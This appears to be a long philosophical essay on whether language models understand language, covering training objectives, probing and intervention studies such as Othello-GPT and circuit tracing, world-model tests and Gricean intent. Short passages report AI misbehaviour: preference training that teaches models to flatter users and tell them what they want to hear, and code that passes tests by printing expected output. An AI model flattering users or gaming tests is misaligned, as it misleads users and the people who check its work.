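Current chatbots weaken the premise that training rewards only the prediction of text, because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this further training to the redesign of a household product. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but when children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, so it became a toy. WD-40 was developed to displace water, and the company has apparently changed the basic product very little since. Grzankowski and colleagues therefore say that it is still just a water displacer, even though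 people also use it as a lubricant. On this view, a new use changes a thing's function if people also redesign the thing for that use, as developers do with language models.

This supports the claim that a chatbot now has the function of answering questions, but it doesn't follow that its internal states have the function of tracking what the answers are about. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) stresses that teleosemantics requires a function that involves a mapping between internal states and states of affairs outside the system. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for such functions mainly in training on human preferences, because raters favour answers that fit the facts.

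Raters can reward only what they believe or like, though. If a rater wrongly thinks that platypuses bear live young, she will prefer an answer that repeats the mistake. She may also prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe this training as teaching models to tell people what they want to hear. It favours tracking the world when raters know the facts and care about them, but otherwise it favours matching their beliefs and preferences.

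Training on answers that a program checks avoids some of this. If a program grades the exercise about the ball, the reward doesn't depend on what anyone believes or how confident the answer sounds. When developers reward code that works, the reward depends on what a computer does when it runs the code, which a text-only model never encounters in pretraining. The case for a world-tracking function is fairly good here, but only for subjects in which a program can check the answer. A program would need a camera or somebody's report to check whether a platypus is in a stream. Code can also pass a test by printing the expected result without solving the problem.

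Dalla Riva adds that later training can recover distinctions that text supports only weakly. A few thousand rewarded exercises about the Moon could make it worthwhile for a model to keep a distinction that pretraining hardly favoured. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that examples in a prompt could give a model a standard of correctness beyond predicting the next token. This suggestion is harder to fit into teleosemantics, because a prompt doesn't change the parameters. In Dalla Riva's analysis, learning from a prompt doesn't increase the number of states that a model with fixed parameters can tell apart.

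### Have reasoning models outgrown the parrot?

Developers have used these methods to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how such a model first learns to imitate worked solutions written by people and then improves through rewards for its own solutions. It can build later steps on earlier ones, and it can detect a mistake and try another approach.

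Kempt and Lavie think that "stochastic parrot" was a fair description of earlier models and might still fit models with only pretraining. They recommend dropping it for reasoning models, because these models gain information from their own outputs and a parrot does not. They also worry that people who think of chatbots as parrots will underestimate what they can do and fail to take their risks seriously. That worry may be justified, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is inaccurate.

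They don't conclude that the models understand. In their view, reasoning models solve many problems by imitating how people think aloud, without grounding or common sense, and are therefore brittle in ways that human reasoners aren't. They can still call this reasoning because they define reasoning as an ability, which can be "purely behavioral", to solve problems or produce new information. Bender and her co-authors could accept most of this. Their 2021 paper denied that a language model's text refers to anything, but a system might solve problems without reference.

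In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie also cite an experiment in which a model did a task just as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written steps, but failed when it had neither. The extra tokens apparently let the model do computation that the words didn't describe, which is a reason not to rely too much on the written steps. For the training criterion, the checked answers matter more, because checking answers changes what training selects for.

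### Predicting labels and predicting sensations

An image classifier is trained to reproduce labels. If a labeller mistakes a fox for a cat, training penalises the network less for repeating the mistake than for answering "fox". A sceptic who says that a language model's states are only for predicting words should therefore also say that the classifier's "cat" state is only for predicting labels. If the sceptic objects that cats explain most of the "cat" labels, a critic can reply that falling balls explain much of the textbook writing about them.

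The two cases differ in degree. A label depends on little besides what is in the picture, while a sentence also depends on what the writer knows, wants and assumes. So tracking cats helps a vision model predict labels more directly than tracking the world helps a language model predict text. Even so, the network that relied on grass to recognise cows had found an easier way to predict the label than tracking the cows themselves.

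The comparison with people depends partly on how brains learn. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and changes its connections when the predictions are wrong. Alexander thinks this closely resembles next-token prediction. A brain has to learn something about tigers to predict what one will look, sound and feel like in the next second. He suggests that children learn addition partly because it helps them predict what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", though he calls this an oversimplification.

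Alexander also admits that his comparison with reproduction is slightly off. Evolution corresponds better to the companies that design language models for profit, and next-token prediction corresponds to the brain's prediction of sensations. If predictive coding is right, a child and a language model learn from the same kind of objective, so that objective can't by itself rule out understanding. Gomes and Shyam make a more modest comparison, citing research suggesting that people predict upcoming words as they listen, but they allow that such prediction may not be central to how people learn language.

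Sceptics can answer that a child predicts sensations rather than text. That is a good reply, but it changes the criterion from the training objective to contact with the world. They can also answer that we evolved brains that predict because prediction helped our ancestors act. A person who is wrong about tigers may die, whereas a language model that is wrong about tigers gets a slightly higher penalty, and only if the training text contradicts it. Companies drop models that users find unreliable, which is a weak form of the same selection. But they have done so for only a few years, and a model can also please its users by flattering them.

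### The five cases

The criterion gives the expected answer for the sighted child. Even if her brain learns mainly by prediction, evolution favoured brains whose predictions helped people find food and avoid danger, and she constantly finds out whether what she does works. The adult blind from birth has the same evolved brain and tests most of her beliefs in the same way. Colour is an exception, because she learned the word "red" from what other people say, and almost nothing but their reactions can correct her use of it. A sceptic who applied the criterion literally would have to say that her state for "red" is for predicting talk about red things, which would be a poor description of somebody who can explain why stop signs are red.

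There is a good case that the image classifier has internal states whose function is to track what pictures show, although those states may track grass when the engineers wanted them to track cows. Whether a vision-language model has such states depends on its training, because matching captions, continuing text about a picture and controlling a robot reward different things.

A text-only model that has only been pretrained may have world-tracking functions for some subjects and not for others. They are most likely where text depends closely on the facts and no shortcut does nearly as well. Further training on checked answers strengthens the case for such functions in mathematics and code, but does little for facts about platypuses. We can infer from the objective only which solutions training would have rewarded, so researchers have to examine a network to find out which one it learned.

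## Do the representations inside a system separate the cases?

If a text-only model follows the facts in one subject and relies on shortcuts in another, something inside the network should differ between the two. Some people on both sides of the dispute judge understanding by this difference. They hold that a system understands a subject only if internal states that model the subject drive its output, however it acquired those states. A sceptic who adopts this criterion argues that children have such states and language models don't. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on particular networks.

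### Too many sentences for a table

A lookup table is the simplest mechanism that would fail the criterion. It would list every sequence of tokens in the training text with the token that came next, and software would produce text by looking up the sequence so far. The table's entries would stand only for stretches of text.

A language model can't work this way, because there are too many sequences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of ten tokens is

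50,000¹⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

Ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most about 10¹³ strings of that length. Most of the 10⁴⁷ possible strings are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only those that somebody might write. If a writer has just ten reasonable choices at each point, there are 10²⁰ reasonable strings of twenty tokens, ten million times as many as the training text could hold. A table would have no entry for nearly all of them, yet a chatbot usually gives a relevant answer to a question that nobody has asked in those words before.

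This rules out a table of whole sequences, but it doesn't show what the network does instead. It doesn't prove understanding either, because much simpler systems can also handle new input. A program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous two can produce endless new sentences, most of them nonsense. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to sums that nobody has typed into it before. Bender has said that the parroting need not be verbatim, so she never claimed that a language model was a table.

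### Reading a board off a list of moves

Looking for a model of the world inside a large chatbot is hard because nobody can write down everything its internal states should match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, avoided this problem by using a small network and a world they could describe completely, the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour.

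Li and colleagues trained a network with the same design as OpenAI's early language models on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4, and the network learned to predict the next square. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares formed a grid or that discs changed colour. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check that the network hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

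They then used a probe to find out whether the network, which they called Othello-GPT, represented the current state of the board. A probe is a small classifier that takes another network's internal activity as its input. After each move, a layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 numbers. The researchers paired these numbers with the true state of each square (empty, black or white) and trained the probe to predict the state from them. On positions not used in training, the best probe misclassified 1.7 percent of squares. A probe that always answered "empty" would have been wrong about 47 percent of the time.

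A probe can mislead because it is also trained, so it might learn to work out the board from traces of the moves even if the network had not. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Othello-GPT with random parameters, and at the same layer it was wrong 26.2 percent of the time. The probe's lower error on the trained network must therefore come mostly from what Othello-GPT learned.

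The successful probe still did some processing of its own. A simpler linear probe, which only multiplies the numbers by weights and adds them up, was wrong more than 20 percent of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe does work when it reports whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether the disc is black or white. This makes it much less likely that the probe, rather than the model, was working out the layout of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, all learned the layout.

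### Changing the board from inside

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. A tree's rings record the weather of past years, but the tree doesn't use them as a record. To meet the criterion, the internal board has to affect which moves Othello-GPT predicts.

Researchers test this with an intervention, which means changing a network's internal activity and checking whether its output changes as expected. Li and colleagues changed the activity until the probe reported that one disc had a different colour. They used the same mathematics as in training, but left the parameters alone and adjusted the activity:

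x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the activity, p(x) is the board the probe decodes from x, B′ is the board the researchers want it to decode, L is the penalty for the difference between those boards, and α is the size of the adjustment. The researchers repeated the edit at several layers because later layers would otherwise restore part of the original board.

Changing a disc's colour makes some moves legal and others illegal. In 1,000 test positions, the researchers compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12. They also tried 1,000 positions that can't arise in any legal game, so Othello-GPT can't have learned what to do in them from examples. In those positions, the edit reduced the average from 2.59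 errors to 0.06.

So a network that was given only form, and trained only to predict the next token, developed an internal model that drives its output. This refutes the general claim that such training can produce only a list of surface correlations. However, the result concerns a very small world, with 64 squares and a few exact rules.

### Colours, directions and cities

In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary language. They showed the models a few text grids, each labelled with a word such as "left" for the position it marked, and then tested them on related words such as "right". They ran a similar test with colours. Smaller models did badly, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could apply some of the words it had not been shown. Michael's octopus learned to apply colour words in much the same way.

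In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the internal activity of Llama 2 models. The probes could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activity its name produced, and could likewise estimate when historical figures had lived. Text evidently carries a good deal of information about where places are, and the models had organised it somewhat like a map. But such probes mainly show that internal states correspond to the world, and they provide much weaker evidence about whether a model uses those states.

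### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic has looked for both correspondence and use in a commercial chatbot, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which used circuit tracing, a method for following the steps between a prompt and the response.

Individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's calculations using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, and the researchers labelled them by looking at the text that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and drew the result as a diagram called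 an attribution graph.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". A system could get this right because "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur together, or by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas". The words "capital" and "state" activated features that made the model more likely to name a capital. These features and the Texas features together activated features that made "Austin" more likely. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model apparently used the association and the two-step method at once.

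An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the second network doesn't copy it exactly. To test the hypothesis, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features in Claude with activity for California, recorded from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said "Dallas". If its answer had depended only on an association between "Dallas" and "Austin", the edit would not have produced the capital of California. Similar edits with other places also produced the matching capitals.

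This is good evidence that Claude represents the right American state as an intermediate step and uses it to find the answer. It is less clear how often Claude works like this. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among the successes. Willison (2025) also highlights the paper's finding that the same prompt in three languages uses similar circuits. This matters to the parrots argument because the three versions have the same meaning but very different forms.

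### A model of the world or a model of text?

A sceptic can accept these results and still say that the networks have modelled only text. People who write about the capital of Texas write "Austin", so the Texas features might track how people use the word "Texas". The same reply works for Othello-GPT. The list of moves determines the board, so the model's internal board could be a summary of the text so far.

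The sceptic can also imagine a card game whose rules produce the same lists of moves as Othello. No probe could show which of the two games a network's states were about, because researchers themselves supply words such as "board" when they label the probe's outputs.

The objection is right that probes and interventions can't establish what a state refers to. But a "model of text" in this sense is very different from the one in the popular argument. To summarise the moves well, Othello-GPT had to recover lines, neighbouring squares and changes of colour, none of which appear in the lists of moves. Li and colleagues define a world model as an understandable model of the process that produced the sequences. That process is the game in Othello's case, while for text from the internet it includes people and their mistakes as well as the things they write about.

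The same difficulty arises with animals. Some cells in a rat's brain are active only when the rat is in a particular place, and neuroscientists can work out its position from them. The scientists supply the labels here too, but few people conclude that the rat models only its own sensations. There are other reasons to think the cells represent places, such as that the rat moves through those places and benefits from finding its way. To claim that the Texas features are about Texas, a defender of language models also needs reasons from outside the network, such as the features' causal history or what training selected them for.

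### An impossible map of Manhattan

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a system has an internal model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that chooses columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

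Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests of whether a system has a coherent model. The first, compression, requires the system to allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same situation. The second, distinction, requires that when two sequences lead to different situations, the system allows some continuations after one that it doesn't allow after the other. Both tests use continuations of many moves, because a mistake may not show in the next move alone.

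They applied the tests to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city. The table gives their scores as percentages. Of the continuations that separate two situations, the last column gives the share that the network also treated differently.

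| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest with random changes | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. By the older tests, all three seemed to have learned the city. But even the best network failed the compression test about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from this network's routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

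The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours. The network trained on shortest routes gave a valid route 99 percent of the time without detours, but only 69 percent when the researchers replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, and 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The network trained on random walks did much better, completing 74 percent of routes even when three quarters of its turns were random.

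Vafa and colleagues also tested the Othello networks. One that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did badly, but the one trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after detours. Large language models had trouble with simple seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with enough information to determine the seating, but it scored only 21 percent on compression, so it often treated two descriptions of the same situation as if different statements could follow them.

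In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. The network had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning the single law that explains them.

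### Was the map there after all?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found a distinct pattern of activity for almost every intersection. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90 percent of the time. In a separate test, they used a probe on streets it had not been trained on and correctly identified the intersection a turn led to in 89.2 percent of cases.

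The researchers also tested whether the network used this map. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, they edited the network's activity to represent a different intersection, also one turn away. The network then made the correct turn for the new intersection in 93 percent of 200 cases. It never did so without an edit, and did so in only 8 percent of cases when they put in a random intersection. Another part of the activity worked like a compass pointing towards the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

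Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to how the network stores its map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activity, so their patterns overlap. On long rides far from the destination, which were rare in training, the pattern for the current position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can interfere with it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. In 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, the researchers could read the right position at the end of both routes every time, even in the 94 pairs that failed, so something must have gone wrong later in the ride. When they strengthened the pattern for the correct position throughout, the compression score rose from 52 to 69 percent.

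So a bad map reconstructed from a network's output doesn't prove that the network contains a bad map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) raise the related problem that long journeys also test planning. They used shorter journeys to separate planning from knowledge of the map, and found that networks with more layers did substantially better.

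But Beckmann and colleagues didn't find much of a map in two of Vafa's networks. They could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in the one trained on shortest routes and 17.1 percent in the one trained on altered shortest routes, though both had a working compass. This fits Dalla Riva's argument that training rewards only the distinctions that help prediction, since a taxi that always takes the shortest route covers far fewer combinations of streets than one that wanders. Even the better network had trouble using its map reliably, which matters if understanding requires the ability to apply what one has learned.

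### Would people pass the same test?

Vafa and colleagues compare their networks with a perfect map, not with people. A person following 60 compass directions through Manhattan without looking would probably lose track of her position well before the end. People's mental maps of familiar places are also inconsistent. In a 1978 study by Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe, people tended to place Reno east of San Diego because Nevada is mostly east of California, but Reno is further west.

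People would also fail some versions of the compression test in conversation. They often choose differently between two medical treatments when a doctor gives survival rates instead of death rates, even though the numbers are equivalent. A sceptic who says understanding requires treating every description of the same situation alike therefore faces the overgeneralisation objection again, because people would not understand medicine or geography by that standard.

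The detour test is fairer to people and more damaging to the weaker networks. Someone who knows a city can usually find another route when a street is closed, and if she gets lost she can look at a sign or ask. The network trained on shortest routes could hardly cope with an occasional wrong turn. The test shows a difference in how well each can use what it has learned, without holding the network to a standard that people fail.

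### Physics in coloured squares

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) also tests for a gap between what language models can say about a concept and what they can do with it, using 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity and buoyancy. In the easier part, models had to identify a concept from its Wikipedia definition with the name removed. GPT-4 got 95 percent right, and human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions it wrote.

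In the harder part, each question showed three pairs of small coloured grids. All three pairs illustrated the same concept, for instance by showing a block of squares falling to the bottom of the grid, and the task was to choose that concept from four options. On the main test set, people got 89.5 percent right and the best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 46.5 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. On another set, with grids from an existing puzzle collection, people got 77.8 percent and the best model got 55 percent.

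The researchers conclude that the models are stochastic parrots about these concepts. They also checked whether the unusual format was to blame. GPT-4o correctly described the objects in the grids and their changes in 86.7 percent of a sample, and training smaller models on more grids didn't help, so it's unlikely that the models failed because they couldn't read the grids.

Still, a low score could mean that a model lacks the concept, or that it has the concept but is bad at recognising it in an abstract drawing. A person can understand buoyancy and be poor at visual puzzles. People could also look up any concept they found unclear, though this would hardly explain a gap of more than 40 points. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are evidence about that generation. They do show that a system that defines gravity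 correctly may still fail to recognise it at work.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, reached the opposite conclusion by asking models to use invented languages. They tested what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, which holds that a model's behaviour can be explained by patterns such as surface-level syntax and which tokens occur together. Bender calls "stochastic parrots" a description, not a hypothesis, so they tested a version of the popular argument rather than hers.

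The researchers gave models a description of each language in English, with no examples. They designed the rules so that a correct answer would look very different from ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and a Qwen model, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning both on and off. They collected 50 answers from each for every task.

One group of tasks tested whether models just repeat what is in the prompt. Some prompts listed letter pairs that are rare in English but asked for an ordinary English story. Others presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. With GPT-4o, the rare pairs typically made up 0.2 percent of the letter pairs in the English stories and 56.6 percent in the invented-language stories. Both prompts contained the list, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

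In another group, models had to add a second, irrelevant verb to every verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the instructions also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs. This goes against a strong regularity in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations with about 15 rules or more. In one, the past tense ending in the first language marked the future in the second, so copying the endings would change the meaning. Another used mainly numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning sometimes produced exactly the right translation. On the version with numbers and punctuation, its typical answer scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to the correct one. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0.

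These results are strong evidence against the hypothesis as the researchers define it, at least for the better models. It is very hard to explain an exact translation into an unfamiliar symbol system by how often those symbols occur together. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for parts of the prompts and answers, and found only one phrase, which appeared in unrelated contexts.

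But the evidence is weakest for the kind of system the 2021 paper discussed. Llama was the closest of the five to a model trained only to predict text, and on the story task it used the rare pairs about as much when told to write ordinary English as when told to use them. The study also looked only at outputs, so it supports the claim that suitable internal states exist but doesn't identify them. Zimmerman and colleagues say they haven't shown reasoning or anything equivalent to human understanding. Since the models translated forms into other forms, Bender and Koller could accept the results without giving up their claim about meaning.

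### Which of the five have the right kind of states?

The evidence about the sighted child comes from her behaviour, since nobody can edit her brain to see whether her answers change. When a ball rolls behind the sofa, she looks for it there and can say where it went. This would be hard to explain without an internal state that stands for the hidden ball and guides what she does. The adult blind from birth passes the test on the same kind of evidence, even for colour, because she can make sensible inferences about the colours of invented objects.

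The image classifier passes the test only on a narrow subject, because its internal states model how things look in photographs but not what they do. The vision-language model passes on a wider range of subjects, and researchers have changed what such a model outputs about an image by editing its internal activity, much as they changed Othello-GPT's moves.

Text-only models meet this criterion in some subjects and not in others. Othello-GPT and the taxi networks count as text-only if lists of moves are text. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board and uses it. One taxi network has a map that it uses less reliably, and another, with the same objective and the same kind of data, has hardly any map. The criterion therefore doesn't show that text-only models never understand, or that a chatbot understands physics because it has an internal state representing Texas.

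The sceptic can still deny that an internal model is enough for understanding. An ordinary chess program keeps an exact record of the board and uses it to choose every move, yet many people would hesitate to say that it understands chess. If they are right to hesitate, an internal model is at most a necessary condition for understanding.

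## Does taking part in communication separate the cases?

Perhaps a chess program doesn't understand chess because it isn't really playing. It doesn't want to win or know that it has an opponent. Bender takes a similar view of language: people who understand it work together to communicate, each having something to say and working out what the other means. Because this criterion concerns what speakers do with language, not how they learned it, the fact that children learn from patterns doesn't count against it.

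### Two kinds of yawn

The criterion draws on Grice, who asked in 1957 what it is for a person to mean something. Suppose Ruth wants her guests to go home, so she fakes a yawn and hopes they will think it is real. She wants them to believe that she is tired, but she hasn't told them so, because her plan fails if they see through it. If she yawns theatrically and looks at the clock, she wants them to see what she is doing. Grice's account of speaker meaning has three conditions:

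1. The speaker intends to produce an effect in her audience, such as a belief.
2. She intends the audience to recognise that intention.
3. She intends this recognition to help bring about the effect.

Ruth's fake yawn meets only the first condition, while the theatrical one meets all three.

Clark added that conversation is a joint action, like playing a piano duet, in which each person's part depends on the other's. Listeners nod or look puzzled, and speakers rephrase until both are satisfied that they understand each other. Bender adopts this account and extends it to writing, where a reader can't ask the author what she meant but still imagines a mind behind the text.

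### "I didn't say that"

Bender uses a short dialogue from a textbook she wrote with Alex Lascarides to illustrate how far intent goes beyond words. One person wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining, and the other says yes. When the first concludes that the other thinks she should take the umbrella, the other replies, "I didn't say that."

The word "yes" has very little standing meaning, but as an answer to a question, it commits the second speaker to the claim that it is raining. Bender calls this a public commitment because the speaker is now on record, and if the claim is false, she was either lying or misinformed. The listener has to make a further inference about her opinion on the umbrella, and she can deny it. She may have been hinting, or she may think the wind would break the umbrella. To decide, the listener has to consider what she knows and what she expected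 him to conclude.

A chatbot could probably handle this exchange, because people have written down many like it. A good reply wouldn't show whether the chatbot had worked out what anyone meant.

### Listening in

Bender's criterion combines two abilities, interpreting other people's intent and having intent of one's own. The first can occur without the second, as when somebody who taps a phone line understands the whole conversation without contributing to it. Bender and Koller's 2020 definition of understanding requires only interpretation, while "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) mainly denies that there is any intent behind a model's output. So even if a chatbot never means anything by its output, it might still understand its users by the 2020 definition.

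In her 2024 slides, Bender asks about the two abilities separately. Her examples include ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what the user typed.

| System | Has communicative intent? | Recognises the user's intent? |
|---|---|---|
| A sign saying "Dogs must be carried" | No, it represents the intent of the people behind it | No |
| Calculator | Probably only represents people's intent | Only the wish to know what an expression comes to |
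| Flight-booking system | To get the details of a trip and provide matching flights | Only requests it can act on |
| Chatbot | For those like ELIZA, perhaps to produce engaging text on the topic | For ChatGPT, no |

Oddly, a calculator does better than ChatGPT in the last column. Bender's reason may be that a calculator's engineers decided in advance what each key is for, while nobody did this for a language model. But a chatbot connected to a booking service can also act on a request for a flight, and it can handle many more phrasings. If acting on requests is enough for limited recognition, the chatbot has it too. Bender has to defend her answer by arguing that training on form can't teach a system about intent.

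Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for such recognition inside language models. People sometimes show a chatbot a finished project because they want appreciation, and the chatbot criticises the code instead. Using a linear probe on the models' internal activity, Kwon could distinguish users who wanted appreciation from users who wanted an evaluation, even when the wording gave no direct clue. The probe worked in six models from four families, and also on versions that had only been pretrained. A similar test distinguished people who wanted support from people who wanted practical help. Three of the six models nevertheless tended to give the wrong kind of response.

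This is some evidence against a simple "no", and the result for pretrained versions is especially relevant to the argument about form. But the evidence comes from a single preprint, and telling two purposes apart is much easier than working out what a particular person means. Researchers also disagree about whether chatbots track other people's beliefs or use shallow cues that usually give the same answer.

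### Classifiers and infants

An image classifier has no communicative intent, but the criterion doesn't apply to it because it doesn't use language. Critics could use vision models as counterexamples to the premise about pattern learning, but not to this criterion.

Infants meet the criterion before they can talk. Most begin to point at things around their first birthday. An infant may point at a dog, look round to see whether her father has noticed, and point again if he hasn't. She seems to want him both to attend to the dog and to realise that she wants him to.

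She probably has no thought about his recognising her intention, though, and most adults don't have such thoughts when they chat either. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* deals with this worry by allowing intentions to be implicit. A speaker's thought only has to explain what she says. She doesn't need to be able to describe her intention or have the concept of communication. If somebody says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes that a flying mammal is stuck there, she means the animal, not sports equipment.

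Accepting implicit intentions avoids holding children to an unreasonably high standard, but it also makes the standard easier for machines to meet. When Lindsey and colleagues edited the internal activity associated with Texas in Claude, its answer changed to match the edit, so an internal state helped to explain the output. A sceptic who accepts implicit intentions has to deny that this state was a thought about Texas.

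### Can a chatbot mean anything?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* gives several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions. One is that software converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. This is true only of the model's input. As Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, later processing gives each occurrence of a word its own representation, which depends on the context.

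Another reason given for denying that models have intentions is that developers train them only to predict tokens, so any intention a model had would be to predict a token. But a training objective doesn't determine what the trained system does internally. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people have many other intentions. The blog post *Denotation Without Answerability* adds that a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention intentions either, although people have them.

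The paper's point about randomness is stronger. A person can choose between several ways of answering a question, but they normally express the same thought. A language model draws its tokens at random and may contradict itself when asked the same question again. If its answer changes from yes to no, it is hard to believe that it had a settled answer to communicate. This is good evidence about questions on which the model's answers vary, but not about those it answers consistently.

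Stone and Stojnić also doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, and their reasons apply to chatbots trained on people's ratings. Training rewards texts, not the thoughts they express. It might favour answers that begin with "Yes", for instance, whichever view the user has just put forward. Paid workers give the ratings, which therefore reflect what raters generally like rather than what a particular user believes. Finally, many philosophers think an intention involves commitment. Someone who intends to catch the 8:15 train stops considering plans that would make her miss it. Choosing whatever text is likely to earn the highest reward doesn't seem to commit a system to anything.

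But developers can reward other things. For example, they could train a system to phone restaurants and reward it only if a table is waiting when the customer arrives. To succeed, the system has to make the person who answers believe that somebody wants a table, and the easiest way is to let her recognise that this is the purpose of the call. Training would therefore favour behaviour that fits Grice's three conditions quite well. Whether the system would *intend* the result depends on what an intention is.

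*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories on which having a belief or desire means being disposed to act in certain ways, or being interpretable as having it. The paper concludes that language agents, systems that use a language model to pursue goals, have beliefs and desires on all the viable theories of these kinds. But it acknowledges that thermometers might have them too on some versions, which makes the result less impressive. Stone and Stojnić, by contrast, think that the instructions, search results and reasoning steps added in agents constrain what the model produces without making it any better at recognising what a user needs to know.

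Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the strongest opposing view, which Stone and Stojnić describe as a "Whole Hog Thesis" that ChatGPT makes assertions, asks questions and has beliefs and desires just as people do. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be, given what we know about how it works. The objection is fair, and the example of the restaurant caller suggests a possible answer. An ordinary chatbot is a less convincing case because its training mostly rewards text that people like.

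Some philosophers think that a conversation doesn't require intent on both sides. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that people really converse with chatbots, without crediting the chatbots with consciousness or subjective intentions. Monti calls them "linguistic machines", which can perform communication without being communicative agents. The two descriptions may be compatible, since the first is about the conversation and the second is about the chatbot.

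### Is intent too much to require?

In *Do Language Models Communicate?*, Perez Leon (2024) argues that the 2021 paper's requirements would rule out much ordinary communication. She says communication can involve intent but doesn't require it, because intent is often absent or unreliable. She draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who stressed that writing has to remain readable without its author, even after the author's death. On her account, understanding means arriving at the best guess or interpretation, which language models could be said to do.

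An example from Stone and Stojnić supports part of this. A doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse gives a patient a test at four. She is wrong about what the doctor meant, but it would be strange to tell her that the message had no meaning. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a sentence, including one from a chatbot, can have a public meaning its speaker didn't intend, but they don't conclude that the chatbot means anything by it.

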